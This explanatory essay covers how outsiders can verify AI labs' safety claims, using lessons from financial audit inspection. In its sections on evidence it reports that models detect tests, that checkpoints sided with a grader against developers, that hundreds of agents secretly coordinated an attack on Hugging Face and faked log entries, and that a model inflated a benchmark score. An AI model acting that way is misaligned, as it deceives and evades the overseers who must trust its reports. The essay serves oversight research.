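EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, questions the Big Four's results in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He calculates that earlier trends pointed to a Big Four rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, not 8%. Meanwhile, the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, and Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some, though he admits this is speculation.

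Enforcement did weaken. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 auditing cases completed in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five afterwards. But enforcement is separate from inspection, so the drop doesn't show that inspectors became lenient.

The deficiency rate could also have fallen because the PCAOB changed which audits it inspects. The PCAOB chooses most of them because they look risky. Suppose that 10% of all audits are high-risk, and that 40% of those are deficient, compared with 5% of the rest. If high-risk audits make up 60% of the inspectors' sample, they will find a deficiency rate of 26%. If they switch to choosing entirely at random, they will find a rate of 8.5%, although no auditor has improved. There is no evidence that the PCAOB made such a change, but it could remove the doubt by publishing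 a separate rate for the audits it picks at random.

Results elsewhere were less encouraging. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a worldwide survey of audit regulators in which problems found in audit inspections rose slightly in 2025.

Most research suggests that inspections improve audits. Some governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting auditors in their countries. Phillip Lamoreaux used this to compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not, among auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Those it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began.

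Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after the PCAOB began its oversight, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Both studies measure quality indirectly. Neither could check the accounts against the true figures, as the engineers in Gujarat could for pollution.

### Who checks the inspectors?

Kramer's suspicion about the PCAOB illustrates a problem that Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. Power argued that auditing moves the need for trust without removing it. People who distrust a company have to trust its auditor. If they distrust the auditor too, they need an inspector, and then someone to check the inspector. He also observed that auditors tend to examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the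 work itself.

The PCAOB is now moving in that direction. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* quotes the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, as saying that the "primary focus" will be each firm's system of quality control. A new standard for those systems takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). Inspectors will then often be checking how a firm supervises auditors who test a company's controls over its own records, several steps removed from the sales and bank balances themselves.

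In the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment*, Logothetis reasonably argues that deficient audits often result from poor training, supervision or staffing, which a review of one file may not reveal. The PCAOB will also keep reviewing some individual audits. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that the board may inspect more of them, using firms' internal assessments to find the risky ones. That could make inspections more efficient, but inspectors could then miss the problems a firm itself overlooks. Selecting some audits at random would guard against this.

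One answer to Power is that the checking can stop with anyone who makes their own observations and is penalized for being wrong. The Gujarat experiment partly supports this. A single layer of engineers taking their own readings greatly reduced false reporting, and nobody needed to inspect the engineers for two years. But the auditors, not the engineers, lost money for inaccuracy, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

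Seeing the evidence or having money at stake does not by itself make a checker reliable. The laboratory that tested Celotex's insulation saw the fire-resistant boards and left them out of its report. Bond insurers had their own capital at stake before 2008 and still guaranteed mortgage bonds that failed.

Meeting both conditions isn't enough if the checker's method has the same flaw as the auditor's. The engineers in Gujarat used the same measuring methods as the auditors, so they could catch invented readings but would not have exposed a faulty method. Likewise, if a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, an inspector who reruns the evaluation will get the same misleading result.

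PCAOB inspectors only partly meet the conditions. They see the auditor's files but don't normally confirm the company's cash themselves, and the public can't easily tell if the inspectors are too lenient. Kramer suggests that companies ask their auditors what changed between the draft and final inspection reports, and that Congress investigate. These steps would add two more layers of checking.

The economist David Rahman proposed a different way to keep a monitor honest. An employer can secretly arrange for a worker to break the rules now and then, and reward the monitor for reporting it. The employer already knows that the worker broke the rules, so nobody else has to check the monitor's work on those occasions.

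The question of who checks the checkers also matters less with each added layer. In the purchasing officer's example, perfect oversight of an evaluator with a 20% chance of passing everything added much less confidence than a second independent test. If the officer thought half of all evaluators passed everything, oversight would add more, raising confidence from 78% to 88%. Checking the checkers is most useful when they are as unreliable as Gujarat's auditors were. Once they are more reliable, another test usually adds more.

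### Proposals for AI auditors

Most proposals for overseeing AI auditors would give them better incentives. Few would add evidence about a model directly.

| Proposal | What it improves | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| A body that inspects auditors | Incentives, and evidence if it reruns tests | It may inspect only paperwork |
| Accreditation | Evidence about the auditor | A competent auditor can still do poor work |
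| Liability for false assurance | Incentives | Auditors can't pay for a catastrophe |
| Assigned auditors | Incentives | There are few auditors to assign |
| A levy or pooled fund | Incentives | Whoever controls the fund gains influence |
| Government testing | Evidence | Governments may lack staff or face political pressure |

Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with standards that need final government approval. Because there are so few leading labs, it could re-examine every audit instead of a sample. It would be most useful if it also reran some of the auditor's tests on the model, which would require its own right of access to the model.

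They also propose accreditation with several tiers and specialties, so an auditor might qualify to assess cybersecurity but not biological risk. This would require more than California's proposed register of auditors. An accreditor could borrow Rahman's idea by giving applicants a model with a hidden flaw and seeing who finds it. That would test their skill, though an auditor who passes could still be careless or lenient with a paying client.

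Liability would let people who relied on a false assurance sue the auditor. It would discourage careless approvals, but an auditor with $20 million could pay only 2% of the damage from a $1 billion disaster. Auditors might also refuse to give opinions. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act made credit rating agencies liable as experts for ratings quoted in certain offering documents, and the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. Some new asset-backed bonds couldn't be sold without quoting ratings, so the SEC's staff quickly waived the requirement to quote them.

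Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established best practices. That would keep auditors in the market, but it would also protect an auditor who carefully followed a bad method.

Assigning auditors would stop labs from shopping for a lenient one. The US Senate voted for a similar plan for credit ratings in May 2010. Under an amendment by Senator Al Franken, a board overseen by the SEC would have chosen which agency gave each structured product its first rating, though the issuer would still have paid. House and Senate negotiators replaced the plan with a study, and the SEC never set up the board. Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve their methods. A board could give them a reason by assigning more work to agencies with better records, but AI auditors' records are still too short to compare.

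The small number of possible auditors is a bigger obstacle in AI. The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas only a few organisations could audit a leading AI lab, and some already have ties to one. An auditor also needs time to learn a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings.

A levy on labs could pay auditors from a common fund, so that no lab could punish a bad report by withholding a fee. Credit rating agencies faced that risk when the issuers they rated paid them. But if labs still chose their auditors, a lenient auditor would still attract more work, so a levy works best when someone other than the lab assigns the auditor. A levy also shifts influence to whoever controls the fund. For example, fees on listed companies and brokers finance the PCAOB, but the SEC approves its budget and has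 cut it. A levy would not address the dependence of an evaluator like METR, which takes no payment from labs but relies on them for access.

### Should governments do the testing?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine US auditing systems in high-risk industries. Governments were more involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, and checking was costly or required sensitive information. In aviation, public bodies help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, they mostly oversee the private firms that do this work.

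Advanced AI scores high on all of these factors, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, particularly those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could examine governance and security, and test models through ordinary access, under public supervision. Industry fees would pay part of the cost. Public testers would then handle the tests from which a lab has the best reasons to exclude private auditors, such as those that involve classified knowledge of weapons.

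The study describes how governments divide the work but doesn't measure which arrangements work best. Heavy involvement by aviation regulators did not prevent the failures over the Boeing 737 MAX.

Staffing is another difficulty. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people for AI auditing, and those people could often earn more at a lab. Public testers also face political pressure, which secrecy makes harder to detect. A government could limit that risk by publishing how many models it tested, how many failed, and whether the labs fixed the problems before release, none of which would be useful to a weapon-maker.

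## Where can independent evidence enter AI assurance?

Government testers, private auditors and university researchers can collect evidence about a model without relying on the lab's word. The table lists seven ways to do so, each with a false claim it could expose.

| Entry point | False claim it could expose | Access needed | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator's private tests | "The model can't do this" | The model, without the lab reading the questions | Dangers the evaluator didn't think of |
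| Rerunning a sample of the lab's tests | "We ran these tests and got these scores" | The lab's questions, code and tested model | Whether the tests were any good |
| Matching the tested and deployed models | "This is the model we tested" | Answers from both | Whether either is safe |
| Usage logs and incident records | "Nothing has gone wrong" | Complete, unaltered records | Dangers that haven't appeared yet |
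| Interviews and whistleblowers | "We follow our procedures" | Staff who can speak freely | Anything the staff don't know |
| Tests by rival labs | "Our models are as hard to misuse as anyone's" | The rival's model, ideally with some safeguards off | Faults that all labs share |
| Outside research on released models | "Customers get what we described" | A customer's account | Anything about unreleased models |

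### Private tests

The most direct check is for an evaluator to write its own questions and put them to the model. SecureBio did this when it found the early OpenAI variant that refused almost nothing, and OpenAI replaced the variant as a result. But an evaluator who uses the lab's ordinary interface shows the lab every question, and the questions could then leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study as strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models.

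The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which labs almost never share. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to keep both the weights and the questions secret.

The test runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of all the software running in the enclave. The lab and the evaluator each compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on. If it matches, the lab sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, sends the results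 to the evaluator and shuts down. Either side can redact parts of its own code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

AVERI, an auditing research institute led by Miles Brundage, used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased questions from MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a test with its own questions. A 2024 trial had used only public stand-ins for the secret model and questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

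MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the pilot's evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and that Google's own services signed and verified the report on what software was running. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. In the pilot, Google both ran the cloud and owned the model, so the evaluators had to trust the company they were testing. Using another company's cloud would reduce that reliance.

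AVERI gave the results of its pilot to Google in confidence, so the public learned nothing from it about how safe Gemini is. Customers can therefore use the pilot only as evidence about a testing method.

### Rerunning a sample of the lab's tests

A lab might report 1,000 test results, which is too many for most auditors to repeat. Suppose the lab has misreported 5% of them. A result picked at random then has a 95% chance of being correct, and the chance that n such results are all correct is 0.95ⁿ. The auditor who reruns n of them will find at least one misreported result with probability

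1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Results rerun | Chance of finding an error if 5% are misreported | If 1% are misreported |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The formula doesn't contain the total number of results, so 59 reruns work about as well for 10,000 results as for 1,000. An officer might think there was a 20% chance that the lab had misreported 5% of its results, and otherwise expect every rerun to match. Twenty matching reruns would reduce the officer's estimate of that chance to about 8%, and 59 would reduce it to about 1%.

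Sampling is much worse at finding a single falsified result. If a lab falsifies one result in 1,000, an auditor who reruns 59 of them has only a 5.9% chance of picking the falsified one. A lab with one alarming result needs to falsify only that one. Auditors should therefore rerun every result on which the safety argument depends, and sample the rest.

The auditor also has to choose the sample, and only after the lab has committed to its results. Even then, a small exaggeration may pass for chance, because models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If a rerun exposes a misreported result only half the time, the chance of finding one in 59 reruns is 78%, and the auditor needs 119 reruns to bring it back to 95%.

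Repeating a badly designed test does not expose its flaws. An auditor who uses the same questions and faulty answer key will get the same misleading scores, whether they check 20 of 1,000 results or all of them. Auditors can address this by spending part of their budget on different questions.

Repeat measurements exposed widespread false reporting by auditors in Gujarat, but the published examples from AI are smaller in scale. METR (2026), for example, called a single miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey a significant issue.

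### Is it the same model?

In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the leaderboard's operators tested the released version, it came 32nd.

MINT Research reports that Meta had also tried 27 private variants in the months before. Trying many variants inflates the best score even if nobody cheats. If all 27 were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors (the typical size of a chance error) above their true level.

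An auditor can check whether a lab has released a different model from the one tested by sending both the same prompts and comparing the statistical patterns in their answers. Brundage and colleagues include this check in the second of their assurance levels. The auditor has to repeat it after release, because a lab can change a filter or a hidden instruction without changing the model itself. An enclave can establish what ran during the test, but it isn't enough alone because customers use the model somewhere else.

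Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine earlier versions of a model too. As MINT Research explains, Apollo expects some kinds of scheming to appear partway through training and then disappear from view before anyone tests the finished model. In one experiment on versions saved during an OpenAI training run, an earlier version sided with its automated grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late version did so 87% of the time. An evaluator with only one of these versions couldn't have seen the change.

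### Logs, incidents and staff

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. The agents were supposed to be working separately on a hacking benchmark, but they had found a way to leave one another messages. OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research examine the records.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. They significantly revised their report after each return visit, so the public would have received a different account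 if they had stopped after two days.

They also checked what was missing by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 is useful because, if a collection lacked 3% of the messages, the sample would include at least one of the missing ones about 95% of the time.

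Even complete logs can contain false entries. At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, because agents had learned to run one command while appearing to run another. The fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were also far too long to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they might not have noticed if the model's analysis had been deliberately misleading.

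A fuller investigation would need more access. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators couldn't run the main model, and the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

They did speak with nine researchers, who explained how OpenAI had assembled the records. Interviews are most useful for learning how records were put together and whether people follow a written procedure when a deadline is close, but they are poor evidence about what a model can do.

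Staff who are free to speak can also tell outsiders things that no auditor has thought to ask about. In May 2024 the news site Vox published documents showing that OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Before then, an outsider might have taken former employees' silence as a sign that they had no complaints. Brundage and colleagues want protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the highest level of assurance, rewards for people who reveal undisclosed computing power.

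### Rivals and outside researchers

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists the models as OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Both companies temporarily relaxed some external safeguards in order to test the models themselves.

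According to VentureBeat, both labs found that the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards. General chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. A business that had assumed all of OpenAI's models were about equally safe would have had to reconsider.

A rival lab can provide independent evidence because it has skilled staff, its own tests and no wish to flatter a competitor. But when two labs test each other's models, each has a reason to soften its criticism, because the other is about to publish findings too. Testing in only one direction, or having a third party publish both sets of results, would reduce that pressure. The labs that carried out such an exchange are not obliged to repeat it, and it covered only models already available to the public.

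Anyone with an account can do similar work on a released model. A LessWrong writer, for example, caught Claude Fable 5.2 inflating a benchmark score. Outside researchers are the hardest evaluators for a lab to influence because they don't need any lab's permission to publish. Their main disadvantage is that they start after release, when customers already depend on the model.

### What auditors stop taking on trust

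Brundage and colleagues combine these checks into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor relies on the lab for fewer things. The last column gives their estimates, published in January 2026, of the date by which each level might be practical.

| Level | What the auditor stops taking on trust | What the auditor still assumes | Practical by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The lab's account of what the model does in standard tests | Most of what the lab says about itself | Already |
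| AAL-2 | That the lab ran its tests as described, released the model it tested and followed its policies | That the parts not sampled are similar, and that the lab isn't actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | The lab's choice of what to show | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | The lab's good faith, its logs and its hardware | That nobody has an entirely unknown way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

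The two later dates depended on large investments starting soon.

AAL-1 audits typically take a few weeks, and the paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first such audits. An auditor at this level could report finding no sign that a model reliably helps with new cyberattacks, but couldn't rule out an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, or a second, more dangerous model that the lab never mentioned.

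By late 2026 METR had done most of what AAL-2 requires, but in separate projects. At Anthropic it studied internal data and interviewed staff, and in the four-lab exercise it tested the labs' best internal models. It did not rerun the labs' own tests in either project. The paper's date for AAL-2 was therefore roughly right for what was technically possible, but too early for what labs and evaluators would arrange.

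AAL-3 looks unlikely by early 2027 because it requires authority to examine any system, process or decision over several years. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic is the closest arrangement so far, but Anthropic can end it. AAL-4 is further away. It would use signed hardware reports like those in the double-blind pilot, but that pilot involved a small model on a single graphics chip, and labs train and run their best models on many thousands of chips.

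The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) mostly measure protection against a careless or dishonest lab. An honest lab and an honest auditor can still make the same mistake, and Brundage and colleagues accept that even an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available safety techniques. At AAL-4, they ask for several audit teams with "no shared dependencies", which would also protect against some of these mistakes.

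### An evidence record

A hospital's purchasing officer can't carry out any of these checks, but can ask who did. A simple evidence record would contain the answer. Each entry would state how a document's author knows what the document reports. "Observed" means the author tested the model, "re-performed" means the author repeated someone else's test, "read" means the author studied the results, and "cited" means the author accepted another party's conclusion.

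This invented record supports the claim that Model X is below a sound danger threshold for biological weapons.

| | Support | How its author knows | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lab's biology test | Observed | Model X, version 1 | 2 February |
| B | System card | Read | A | 1 March |
| C | Consultant's review | Read | B | 20 March |
| D | Insurer's approval | Cited | C | 4 April |
| E | Auditor's rerun of 59 results | Re-performed | A's questions, version 1 | 10 April |
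| F | Evaluator's private test | Observed | Model X, version 2 | 2 May |
| G | Lab's danger threshold | No evidence given | None | 10 January |
| H | Industry standard with the same threshold | Cited | G | 1 June |
| I | Lab's revised safety framework | Cited | H | 1 September |

The officer can trace any entry back through the source column. D leads to C, then B, then A, so the insurer, the consultant and the system card all rely on the same test. The auditor's rerun (E) is good evidence that the lab reported that test honestly, but it used the same questions, so only the private test (F) could have exposed a flaw in them.

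The officer would be 99.96% confident that the model is safe if all six documents, A to F, counted as separate passes of the invented test used earlier, but 96% confident if only A and F counted as separate tests. Even the 96% figure assumes that the two versions of Model X don't differ in any way that matters. The officer should ask about this, because the evaluator tested version 2 and everyone else relied on version 1.

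The last three entries are circular, because the lab defends its threshold by citing a standard that copied the threshold from the lab. The dates show that the lab chose the threshold first, in January, without giving evidence for it.

Keeping such a record would take little effort, but some authors might exaggerate, for instance by writing "observed" when they had only watched a demonstration. A false entry is at least a specific statement that somebody can check and that the author can be liable for. Some shared errors would still go undetected. If Model X recognises tests and behaves well in them, A and F could both be wrong for the same reason.

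### The costs of looking

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. For the smallest lab that Illinois will require to hire an auditor, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Staff are scarcer. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's work, going by Bot Mutiny's staffing figures. Repeating it every quarter at five labs would take about a dozen people working full-time and would answer only one question, how fast AI is speeding up research.

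A lab may replace a model before a months-long audit of it is finished. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each thing about as often as it changes. An auditor might examine a lab's governance once a year, test each major release, and monitor filters and settings continuously. Some work need not delay a release. Apollo Research argues that outsiders could examine a training run while it is in progress.

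Technology can reduce the security risk of giving outsiders access, but using it often takes time. The enclave in Google's pilot added less than 5% to the computing needed. According to MINT Research, the larger burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. Where an enclave is unsuitable, auditors can work at the lab on monitored computers, as investigators and some METR staff already have. Each extra person with access to the weights or to weapons tests still adds to the risk of a leak.

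Secrecy is the hardest concern to judge, because a lab can have a good reason to withhold information and also benefit from doing so. Brundage and colleagues would have an independent body quickly settle disputes over what a lab may withhold. If the lab still refused access without adequate justification, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

A badly chosen scope can waste the effort put into an independent audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology points to a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Before paying for deeper access, a regulator or customer should decide which false claim would do the most harm, then pay for the check that could expose it.
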